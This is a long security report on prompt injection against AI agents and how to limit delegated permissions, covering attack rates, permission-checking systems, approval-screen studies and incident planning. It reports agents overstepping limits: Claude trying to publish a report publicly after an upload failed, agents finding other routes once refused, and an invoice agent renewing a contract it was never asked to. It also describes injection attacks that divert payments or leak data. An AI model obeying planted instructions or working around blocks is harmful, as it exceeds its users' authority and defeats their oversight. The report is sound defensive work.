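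The main reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test, all the successful attacks against Opus 5 were in one of the 14 scenarios. The overall rate of 0.54% means that about 15 of the 200 attempts in that scenario succeeded, or 7.5%, and none of the other 2,600 did. If every scenario had carried the same 0.54% risk per attempt, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one success. An average rate therefore overstates the risk to most applications and greatly understates it for the one with the weakness, and a company cannot tell from the average whether its own application has the weakness.

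Attempts also affect one another. An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on the hundredth try than on the first, unless someone notices the earlier attempts. Once an attack works, copies of it are likely to work on other users of the same application. So a thousand identical emails might produce no successes or several hundred, even if the average is one. Attacks transfer less reliably to other models. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, but on none of the closed models.

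### Can injection be eliminated?

The Decoder covered Anthropic's browser results under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the results do give good reason for optimism. Without safeguards, the success rate of browser attacks fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. With auto mode, no attack succeeded. Anthropic also points out that its tests favor the attacker. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company's application is set up and risks detection with each attempt.

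Even a test with no successful attacks leaves some risk. No attack succeeded against auto mode in 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 scenarios. When an event never occurs in N independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/N, which is 0.23% here. The limit would be higher if the ten attempts within a scenario tended to fail together. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a success, more than were made in the entire 2026 competition. Attackers may also know more about their target than Anthropic assumes, because they can practice on a product that anyone can buy, as EchoLeak's discoverers did.

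The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it "very possible" that developers will never prevent prompt injection as fully as they can prevent SQL injection, because models do not separate instructions from data. The NCSC, as quoted by The Record, advises treating injection as "a residual risk" that no product can fully remove, and managing it through the design and operation of the whole system. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that injection might never be fully solved.

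Both warnings are older than Opus 5, but they still apply despite better test results. The NCSC's argument is about whether a guarantee is possible, so it would hold even at a failure rate of one in a million. The NCSC does not deny that developers can make attacks rarer. The practical disagreement is over how much risk is tolerable, which depends on the application's permissions. A failure rate of 0.2% may be acceptable for a tool that summarises public news, but it is hard to accept for an agent that can pay any supplier without approval, because one successful attack could cost more than the agent saves.

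### A rate to plan with

A reasonable planning assumption is that each attempt by a skilled attacker has a 0.2% to 4% chance of succeeding against a current model from a leading developer. The low end is Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, which is also about the highest rate consistent with auto mode's perfect score. The high end is slightly above OpenAI's figure for Sol. A higher rate is appropriate for an older model, or one whose developer publishes no figures, until someone has tested it.

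Suppose a company's mail assistant reads 600 hostile emails a year. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.2% would give a 70% chance of at least one success, and a rate of 3.1% would give about 19 successes. Both results may be too high, because most real hostile emails are cruder than attacks selected from a competition, though they would be too low for a company that an attacker has deliberately targeted. Either way, planners should assume that at least one planted instruction will succeed within the year, and use the range only to estimate how much work such incidents will cause.

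The company can improve the estimate by testing its own application, with its own tools and permissions, against an attacker who can adapt. It should record attempted and completed actions separately. If the model tried to send data out in 3% of attacks but the mail service blocked every message, the company has learned that it depends entirely on the mail service to stop those attacks.

These rates do not apply to users who overreach. If a tool returns any patient's record to anyone who supplies the patient's number, data can leak without anyone deceiving the model, so the failure rate to assume is 100%.

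## Checking and limiting each use of delegated permissions

Software placed between the model and a tool can refuse a harmful call without working out whether an injection caused it. This protects against both misled models and users who ask for too much, as long as the software checks the right thing.

### A refund tool is not permission for every refund

Tool gating means deciding in advance which tools an agent may use at all. An online shop might give its support agent tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds, but none for deleting accounts. The agent then can't delete an account, whatever instructions it receives, unless another of its tools can do so.

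Tool gating controls which tools an agent can use, but not how it uses them. An agent with access to a shop's refund tool could refund $40 to a customer who returned a kettle, or $4,000 to a stranger. The software may check that the amount is a number and the account is text, but both calls would pass. To tell them apart, the shop needs per-call authorisation, which checks each call's values against what the person and the task allow.

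According to Surapani and colleagues, the permission systems of the large cloud providers come closest to this among deployed products. Amazon's, for example, can restrict which groups of actions an agent may invoke. These systems do not determine whether a particular call is authorised for a particular user's task.

### What common toolkits check by default

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether toolkits for building agents check the actual values in a tool call and refuse the call if those values are not authorised. The June audit covered specific public versions of the frameworks LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. For each, it looked for such a check between the model writing a tool call and the tool running.

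All the toolkits limit which tools the model can call, but by default none checks more than the format of the values the model supplies. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks the format of the values and runs the tool. LlamaIndex also matches the name and passes the model's values on. If no tool has that name, the model gets an error message, but no security alert follows. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer choose the permitted actions and use a key with restricted rights. Within those limits, it forwards payment details such as the amount and customer as the model wrote them.

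The audit concerns defaults in public code. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service, reports no vulnerability in the products, and notes that Stripe's remote server may make further checks. Developers can add their own checks, and LangChain offers a component that requests human approval. The risk is that a team assumes the framework already makes these checks.

Dantuluri and Sundi, who reached the same conclusion in their August tests of LangGraph, also examined the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol. Those rules tie each token to one server, so a token stolen from one server can't be used at another. However, the rules don't narrow an agent's permissions when it passes work to a second agent.

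### One payout, checked in five steps

Suppose a shop's agent transfers the day's takings to the shop's bank account. An email that appears to come from the finance department says the account has changed, and the model writes a call to pay $900 into the new one. ScopeGate, the check that Mellafe Zuvic proposes, compares the call with a policy written by the shop's staff:

1. Known tool. The payout tool is in the policy, so the check continues. ScopeGate refuses a call to any tool that the policy does not list, including a misspelt version of a listed one.
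2. Allowed values. The policy lists the accounts that may receive payouts, and the new account is not among them. ScopeGate refuses the call, and the tool never runs. If the call had named the shop's real account, it would have continued to the next step.
3. Money ceiling. The amount must be a finite number between zero and a maximum, perhaps $1,000 for this shop.
4. Repeat protection. The call needs an idempotency key, a unique reference by which a payment service can recognise a repeated request. The surrounding software supplies the key, and ScopeGate refuses the call if it is missing.
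5. Refusal by default. Only a call that passes every step goes ahead. If the check itself fails with an error, ScopeGate refuses the call.

An early version of ScopeGate had a flaw at the third step. It refused amounts greater than the maximum, but any greater-than or less-than comparison with the special computer value "not a number" is false, so it let a payout of "not a number" dollars through. The current version accepts an amount only after confirming that it is within the range.

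None of these steps depends on whether the email was convincing. However, the published procedure does not identify the user. It uses the session only for the idempotency key, so it would treat a trainee and a finance director alike unless the application loads a different policy for each. A fixed list of accounts also suits payouts to one merchant better than refunds to thousands of customers, for which the shop would need a rule linking each refund to the original payment.

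### Why the policy must come from outside the model

The email could change the account in the model's call but not the list of approved accounts, because the shop's staff wrote that list and the model cannot edit it. If the agent kept the list itself and added new accounts it found in emails, the same message could change both the call and the list, and the check would pass.

Mellafe Zuvic applies this rule to every stage, including preparation. A company that asks a model to draft the list of approved suppliers from old correspondence may copy an attacker's account into the policy before the agent starts work. The list must also stay fixed during a conversation, or an attacker could arrange for it to change between two calls. This makes the agent less convenient, because someone has to add each new supplier through a separate process before the agent can pay them.

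### How the check performed

To simulate the output of a misled model, Mellafe Zuvic first ran a fixed tool call through LangChain's normal process. The call changed a merchant's payout account in a simulated payment system. When the same call had to pass through ScopeGate, it failed at the second step.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared bypasses, which included altered spellings, lookalike characters, wrong types of data and missing keys. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and learned the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. Of the other 11 calls, nine were malformed and two were legitimate and went through. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

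These tests were small and used simulated payments, and one person designed both the check and the attacks. By the 3/N rule, no successes in 29 independent attempts would still be consistent with a success rate of about 10%. But a success rate is a poor measure of a check made of ordinary code, because anyone who found a gap could use it every time. The adaptive test shows only that one attacker found no gap in 40 rounds.

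A companion test suggests that such a check matters most for cheaper models. The mean rate of unauthorised attempts was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models tested and 0.189 for the 15 flagships. These rates count tool calls attempted in a sandbox, not successful thefts. Individual results ranged from GPT-4o mini, an older model that attempted the action every time, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never did.

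Both averages are far above the planning range of 0.2% to 4% for current models from leading developers, probably in part because the injections presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's own task. This framing raised GLM-4.7's rate to 100%, from 28% with a cruder injection. Mellafe Zuvic wrote all the scenarios, each with a single exchange, and gives no confidence interval for the difference between the two groups. The comparison is a good reason to test a cheap model before giving it permissions, but the ratio of about three to one may not hold elsewhere.

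### Limits that take earlier calls into account

A maximum amount per refund does not limit how many refunds the agent can issue. If a customer persuades the agent to issue twenty refunds, each just under the maximum and with its own key, all twenty could pass ScopeGate's check.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language that counts each use of a permission. In the main example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report once to a colleague named Alice. The policy requires the text to come from a tool that removes the private fields, and the address to come from a designated staff directory. It would reject an address from a stranger's email or a false one saved in the agent's notes. Agenra counts an attempt before the mail tool runs, so the agent can't retry after an error. This is inconvenient if the message was never sent, but the software often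 can't detect that.

Changing such limits later can unexpectedly block legitimate actions and allow forbidden ones. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and the software uses the first permission on its list that fits, with the B permission listed first. To make the agent's work easier, a developer widens the B permission to cover either file. If the agent then deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time if A is recreated.

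Agenra can check whether a change would break existing jobs. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 changes they had written, and it approved the 21 that would break no jobs and none of the other 30. A change that breaks no jobs can still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one message to two breaks nothing, but it permits a second message that the user never wanted.

### Permissions that narrow at each handover

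*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that attaches a restriction to the permission so that it doesn't get lost at a handover, as it did in the invoice example.

Their example is an agent that summarises a confidential contract and passes the formatting to a second agent. A clause hidden in the contract tells the reader to send the contract's restrictions to an outside web address. Before the work starts, trusted software turns the user's request into a grant. It specifies who holds the permission and for what purpose, along with

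- L, the labels of the data the holder may use, such as "confidential contract";
- O, the operations it may perform, such as reading or sending;
- S, the destinations it may send to;
- d, the number of further handovers allowed.

The first agent can give the second a new grant only if

L′ ⊆ L,  O′ ⊆ O,  S′ ⊆ S  and  d′ < d

and the new purpose falls within the old one. The formatting agent receives permission to transform the text and return it to the user. If it follows the hidden clause, DelegateGuard refuses the transmission, because the web address is not in S′. It also refuses if the agent tries to create a third agent with wider access. Cancelling the first grant also stops a formatting job that is still waiting in a queue.

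Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on 45 attacked workflows and 45 harmless versions of them, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Data leaked in 38 of the attacked workflows (84%) without the monitor and in nine (20%) with it. All 45 harmless workflows finished with the monitor on.

A simple list of allowed destinations achieved the same 20% in a related test with scripted agents, so most of the protection against leaks came from restricting destinations. DelegateGuard's additional features helped in other cases. It refused five actions attempted after the user had cancelled the task and five that would have sent the wrong data to an allowed destination, all of which the list permitted.

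The legitimate tasks finished because the researchers had written accurate permission grants, and small errors in those grants had serious effects. When the researchers added one external address for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. When they left out the permission to send, all 45 legitimate tasks failed. A company would notice the missing permission on the first day, but it might not notice the extra address until an attacker used it.

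### Permitted destinations that outsiders can read

All nine remaining leaks came from the same workflow, and more careful narrowing would not have prevented them. In it, the agent had access to an unpublished software vulnerability report and had to post a review comment in a code repository that outsiders could read. A harmless comment might ask the programmer to add a length check, but a planted instruction could make the agent also include the details of the vulnerability.

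DelegateGuard sees the right agent sending permitted data to a permitted place, for the right purpose. The permission has to cover information derived from the report, since otherwise the agent could not write the comment at all. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this problem affects any monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends. Such a monitor's decision can be written as

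D(h, p, L, o, s)

where h is the holder, p the purpose, L the data labels, o the operation and s the destination. The message itself does not appear in the formula. If the monitor permits a harmless message, it must also permit one containing the whole report, because the inputs to its decision are identical. Whenever a destination is both permitted and visible to outsiders, a misled agent can leak secrets through it. EchoLeak depended on a similar gap, since the browser trusted a Teams address regardless of the data inside it.

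One remedy is to make the destination private, for example by having the agent save a draft that a person publishes. When the researchers treated every permitted destination as internal, the leaks fell to zero. Another remedy is to inspect the message. A content filter stopped every leak in the scripted test, but only 20% of the legitimate tasks finished, because the filter also blocked confidential text on its way to the user who had asked for it. Tran-Truong and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by inspecting content only where outsiders can read it, but they have not tested this. Their test also made leaks easy to detect, because the filter searched for a known marker in the secret text, whereas a real agent could paraphrase.

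### Permissions that end with the job

An agent may need a file for ten minutes but keep access to it all day. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that withdraws each temporary permission when the part of the task that required it ends.

In one example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test. The task's written rules allow it to request a second source file, but not the unrelated packaging notes. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO issues a handle, a temporary reference that permits reading and changing that file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and refuses any further use of it.

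The signal to cancel a permission has to come from a trustworthy source, such as a test the monitor itself ran or a person's decision. The model's statement that it has finished or needs more time has no effect, because otherwise a planted instruction could keep the permission active.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reread a file after permission to read it had ended, and the other version allowed all ten. In six other cases, an agent tried to reuse an old permission to change files, alter the project's version records or contact an outside server. PORTICO stopped all six, and the other version stopped none. These results confirm that cancellation works as designed, which is unsurprising because it was the only difference between the two versions.

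Agents completed fewer tasks with PORTICO in some tests. On a set of bounded coding tasks, they finished 161 of 185 runs (87%) with PORTICO and 180 of 185 (97%) with a fixed list of allowed resources. In supplementary tests on real open-source projects, they succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model with PORTICO, compared with 42 of 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. On another set of 14 real-project tasks, PORTICO did not reduce the number completed.

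Some runs failed because a permission ended too early or covered too little, others because the rules offered no way to request what the agent needed, and others because the model performed badly. When Santos-Grueiro removed the ability to request more access and left only the initial permissions, success on the bounded tasks fell to 21%. Losing one run in ten may be too much for an agent that edits code in files that are not sensitive. The loss is easier to justify when the temporary permission covers payroll records or the right to publish software.

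Text the agent has already read stays in the model's context after a permission is cancelled or expires. A planted instruction can still lead the agent to try to send that text somewhere, so the application also needs to limit where the agent can send data.

### What a human approver needs to see

Written rules cannot settle every case. For example, a first payment to a new supplier may be genuine, so someone has to decide whether to allow it. Many applications pause before such an action and ask the user to approve it. As the ServiceNow and Dispatch attacks showed, the approval must arrive through a channel that the attacker does not control. The approver also needs enough information to recognise a bad request.

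*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the approval request looks harmless. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

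They argue that an approval screen should repeat the user's original restriction word for word. It should show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the software's records rather than the agent's description. It should state the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, in this case that the attachment contains data from the raw invoice rows. It should also let the approver open the records behind that statement and show where records are missing.

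To test this design, the researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the screen. Each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool and values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
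| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of organising those facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the last version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as with the short description and rejected slightly more legitimate work.

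The prompts people see in practice are closer to the top of the table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in deployed agents show a raw command on a single line, which can hide what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but lets any code in the script run on the user's computer.

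An approval should also apply only to the action that the person saw. In Shivakumar and colleagues' system, an approval covers one exact call and expires when the agent uses it. The agent needs a new approval if it edits a message after the person approves it.

### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to approval prompts as they see more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this and explains why the company replaced most approval prompts in its coding agent with the auto mode classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

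Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own code. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the commands were obviously dangerous and the difference was large. The company also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, but this is weaker evidence of fatigue because most of those requests were probably safe.

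Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the least informative screen. One likely reason is that their only job was to review requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers had other work to do and encountered one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to what an employee would face.

People who are not programmers have similar trouble. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these unrequested actions. Some may have welcomed the extra help, so not every approval was necessarily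 a mistake. But 35% of these participants let the agent read private messages that the task did not require.

Yan also tested rules set in advance. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on each action individually. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan did not establish why they were more willing to approve, but setting rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

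Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Refusing a request may not stop an agent either, because agents often look for another way to reach the same goal. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site before the classifier stopped it.

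*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports that the only alternative commercial agents offer to repeated prompts is often review by another model that the user can barely control. Fixed checks can reduce the need for both prompts and model review. Hossain and colleagues tested the software behind their approval screen as an automatic gate, with no human reviewer. For one agent, the gate cut attacks that caused harm from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. They suggest that such a gate should refuse clear violations and send a person only the cases it lacks the evidence to decide.

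People also seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may have been turned down for quality rather than safety, and a user who approves a plan has not reviewed instructions the agent reads later. Still, an organisation will probably benefit more from asking staff a few well-explained questions, such as whether to approve a new payee or a first message to an outside address, than from asking them to approve every step.

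## Planning for misuse before an application is launched

Narrow permissions and careful approvals do not prevent all misuse. A company whose assistant reads hundreds of hostile emails a year should expect at least one planted instruction to succeed. Someone will then have to choose which permission to revoke, possibly at night and with little information. The company can make much of that choice in advance, because the harm an application can do depends on the permissions the company has granted it.

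### An inventory of borrowed permissions

Suppose a wholesaler of building supplies wants to launch an invoice assistant that will read the accounts mailbox, update the records of 800 suppliers and pay invoices of up to $2,000 without approval. Larger invoices go to the finance manager. The payment service limits the assistant to $10,000 per working day and sends its payments in one batch at 4 p.m. Every Friday a clerk compares the week's payments with purchase orders and checks how many supplier records the assistant opened. The payment service makes no further payments until the clerk signs off.

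Ten finance employees can send the assistant requests, but only four are allowed to make payments themselves. A software vendor hosts the assistant and stores its tokens. The company is fictional, and its figures are illustrative.

Its inventory entry for the assistant might look like this:

| Entry | What the wholesaler records | Why responders need it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The finance manager, with a named deputy | Someone has to answer the phone and decide |
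| Credentials | Separate tokens for the mailbox, supplier database and payment service, all shared by the ten employees | Responders must revoke each token separately |
| Readable data | The whole mailbox and all 800 supplier records, including bank details | This is the most that could leak |
| Possible actions | Change any field in a supplier record; pay any bank account within the limits | These are the changes to check and reverse |
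| Outward channels | Email to any address; the reference text on each payment | These are the exits to close |
| Untrusted inputs | Every incoming email and attachment | This is where to look for planted text |

The payment reference is an easily missed way for data to leak. The recipient can read it, so a misled assistant could use it to send out a password or an account number.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends a similar inventory of each agent's owner, purpose, reachable systems and data, and possible actions. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) has a much longer list, which includes model file formats, checksums, training data and graphics processors. Those entries matter to companies that train models, but the wholesaler rents one and would leave most of them blank. OWASP also asks companies to map how data enters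 and leaves each system, and to pay special attention to service accounts and other software identities. But a team could complete the list without recording whose permissions an assistant uses. The wholesaler might then not notice that six employees could use its assistant to make payments they have no right to make.

An inventory that lists only models would also be too coarse, because two assistants can use the same model even if one only summarises mail and the other pays suppliers. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, begins its preparation checklist with an inventory of production models, though it later adds tools and outside connections.

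Finding every application may be the hardest part because, as OWASP notes, existing products often contain unlabelled AI functions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the agency's American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, suggests that organisations regularly compare their registry of agents with the agents actually running. To enforce the registry, they should refuse access to any agent or key missing from it. If an employee set up an agent without registering it, the agent would then not work.

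### OpenAI's three measures

The inventory lists permissions without showing which of them could do the most damage. For that, OpenAI proposes three measures:

- The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after security controls have done their work.
- The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

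The wholesaler's assistant has a large reachable surface because it can open every email and supplier record, send email to any address, and pay any bank account.

To find its maximum completed effect, the wholesaler might start with the $2,000 limit on each invoice. But the assistant can pay another invoice a moment later. Let L be the limit per payment, n the number of payments the assistant can make in a day, C the daily limit, and D the number of working days until someone has to sign off. The most it can pay before the next decision is

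M = D × min(nL, C)

Five payments are enough to reach the daily limit of $10,000, so M is 5 days × $10,000, or $50,000. That is 25 times the limit per invoice. The Friday check ends the count only because payments stop until the clerk signs off. If the clerk only received a report, the total could keep rising by $10,000 a day.

The assistant could do more damage by emailing out supplier records than by making payments. A single email could carry all 800 records, and no one has to approve the assistant's emails. The wholesaler estimates that it would spend $150 per supplier on sending notices and reconfirming bank details, or $120,000 in total. This is the assistant's maximum completed effect, and a company that looked only at its payment limits would miss it. The estimate leaves out the contents of the mailbox, which are hard to price.

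The blast radius is larger than the maximum completed effect because the people who make independent decisions can be wrong, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers often were. If the finance manager approves a false invoice for $30,000, the loss falls outside the maximum completed effect but inside the blast radius. Requiring approval for one action also leaves other routes to harm open. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person can stop a reply, but the agent has already read sensitive records and could still disclose them another way.

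The size of a payment does not always reveal the harm it can do. In another of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and amount are within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which was not part of the task. For the wholesaler, a $1,500 payment could begin a three-year commitment worth far more.

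OpenAI gives no formula or unit for any of these measures, and the equation above is only one way to apply them. The results are more useful for comparing two designs of the same assistant than for comparing companies.

### Four ways to misuse the invoice assistant

The wholesaler can turn the attack patterns into instructions for whoever is on duty. The table covers the assistant as first designed, and the time limits start at the first warning sign. All amounts and times are illustrative.

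| | Diverted payments | Employee overreach | Leaked records | Stolen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outsider's email leads the assistant to change suppliers' bank details | An employee without payment rights submits a false invoice every week | A planted instruction asks for supplier records | An attacker copies the database and payment tokens from the vendor |
| Authority used | The assistant's rights to edit records and pay | The assistant's right to pay, shared by all ten employees | The assistant's rights to read records and send email | The tokens themselves, without the assistant |
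| Worst completed loss | $50,000: five days at the daily limit | $26,000: $2,000 a week for 13 weeks, until an audit | $120,000: 800 records at $150 each | $170,000: $50,000 in payments and $120,000 in records |
| First warning sign | A payment soon after a change of bank details | A payment request from someone without payment rights | An email to an address in no supplier's record | Use of a token from an unfamiliar network address |
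| First action | Cancel the unsent batch and pause payments | Suspend the employee's access to the assistant | Block the assistant's outgoing email | Revoke both tokens at the database and payment services |
| Decision-maker | Finance manager or deputy | Head of internal audit | Software blocks at once; the security officer on call decides when to restore | Security officer on call |
| Time limit | 30 minutes, and always before the 4 p.m. batch | End of the working day | Seconds to block, 30 minutes to review | 15 minutes |

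The time limits differ because the harm develops at different speeds, which OWASP's sample risk register lists as "velocity". A diverted payment waits in the batch until 4 p.m., which may give the finance manager time to cancel it. An email leaves immediately, so a 15-minute response could prevent a second leak but not the first. Software therefore has to block the suspicious email before a person looks at it. OpenAI recommends limiting automated responses to narrow steps that people have approved in advance. Blocking one assistant's outgoing mail is a good candidate because a mistake would only delay the mail.

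Stopping the assistant would have no effect on a thief who already has its tokens. The $2,000 limit would not help either, because the assistant's own software applies it and the thief does not use that software. The $10,000 limit would still work because the payment service enforces it. This is a reason to follow OpenAI's advice to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

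Employee overreach causes the smallest loss in the table but can last the longest. The employee forges a matching purchase order for each invoice, so the Friday check finds nothing wrong. The head of internal audit makes the decision because the employee's own manager might be involved. The first action should also be narrower here, since pausing all payments would hurt suppliers and warn the employee.

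These are worst cases, and most planted instructions that succeed will cost much less. The company can still compare the worst case with the benefit it expects. If the assistant saves $60,000 a year in staff time, a design that could lose $120,000 through one email is hard to justify.

Working through the table before launch also lets the wholesaler change the design. The payment service could refuse any bank account that an employee has not confirmed by calling a number already on file. A misled assistant, or a thief with its token, could then only pay real suppliers too early or twice, and the wholesaler could ask for the money back. The payment service could also check the rights of the employee behind each request, which would stop overreach by the six employees who have none.

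The supplier database could be limited to releasing 50 records a day, if that is enough for normal work. A one-day leak would then cost up to $7,500 instead of $120,000. Someone with a stolen token could collect 250 records before the Friday check, which would cost $37,500. None of these improvements requires anyone to respond faster. The main inconvenience is that every new supplier has to wait for a phone call.

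### What the main guides ask for

The most restrictive guidance comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber agency, announced the guidance on 1 May.

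The agencies warn about a scenario that resembles the wholesaler's plan. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The records look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's identity.

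OpenAI, in contrast, treats an invoice agent as an everyday case in which routine payments proceed and new commitments go to a person. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in this view. But the agencies set no threshold for "low-risk", so each company must decide what qualifies. The wholesaler's first design is clearly not low-risk. The company would have a better case for calling it that with confirmed bank accounts and a daily limit on records, though a cautious reader of the guidance might still object to any agent that pays money.

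The agencies are more specific than OWASP about delegated access. They recommend checking authorisation at every request rather than once at start-up, using credentials that expire when the job ends, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. These steps help more against overreach than against planted instructions. To counter planted instructions, the agencies suggest that agents assess how reliable each data source is, which leaves part of the judgement to the model. They say little about incident response beyond advising that procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent be written and tested.

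OWASP covers the response in far more detail. It describes the team, the communication channels and a severity scale from 1 to 4, on which the worst score in any category sets the level for the whole incident. Its sample targets for a critical incident are containment within 15 minutes, removal of the cause within four hours and restored service within eight. But much of its technical advice, such as checking model files and retraining, is for damaged models. For attacks such as prompt injection, it lists restricting access roles under containment but leaves replacing keys and tokens until removal of the cause, which would be too late for the wholesaler's stolen tokens.

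The Coalition for Secure AI varies its containment advice by type of system. For agents, it recommends disabling tools, tightening authorisation and checking that privileges are as narrow as possible. It also provides a sample playbook for prompt injection. Its framework follows the general cyber incident response guide from NIST, the US standards institute (SP 800-61 revision 3, 2025), and applies it to AI. According to the coalition's summary, NIST replaced a linear cycle of response steps with six continuing functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A company following this approach would treat its inventory and supplier contracts as part of incident response.

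| Guide | Borrowed permissions | Who may stop the agent | Rehearsals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Check every request; use short-lived credentials | No role named | Regular, with no interval given |
| OWASP | List service accounts and access methods; replace tokens after containment | Model governance lead | Quarterly for organisations with 200 to 2,000 employees |
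| Coalition for Secure AI | Disable tools and narrow privileges | Incident commander, with an AI engineer to carry it out | Quarterly |
| OpenAI | Limit permission to the task; stop work and revoke access separately | Each company must name someone | Before an agent gets broad autonomy |

The guides agree that a company should know what it runs, assign roles, limit permissions, test its response, and extend its existing security plans instead of building a separate system for AI. However, they use some terms differently. In OWASP's usage, the blast radius of an incident includes the models, data, services and decisions it has affected, while OpenAI uses the term for the harm that controls would still allow, which a company can estimate before an incident. A company that draws on both should state in its plan which meaning it uses.

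### Who may switch the assistant off

The wholesaler's finance manager knows how to pause payments but may not know how to revoke a database token. The security officer can revoke tokens but may hesitate to stop the company's payments. Each may wait for the other unless the plan specifies who is responsible for each action.

In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample chart of responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an AI engineer does the work. The chart has no row for revoking a credential, although a stolen token would still work after the model was taken offline. OWASP assigns the decision to use a "kill-switch" to a model governance lead, a role that a wholesaler is unlikely to have. OWASP accepts that one person may fill several roles, and suggests a team of five to seven people for organisations with fewer than 200 employees.

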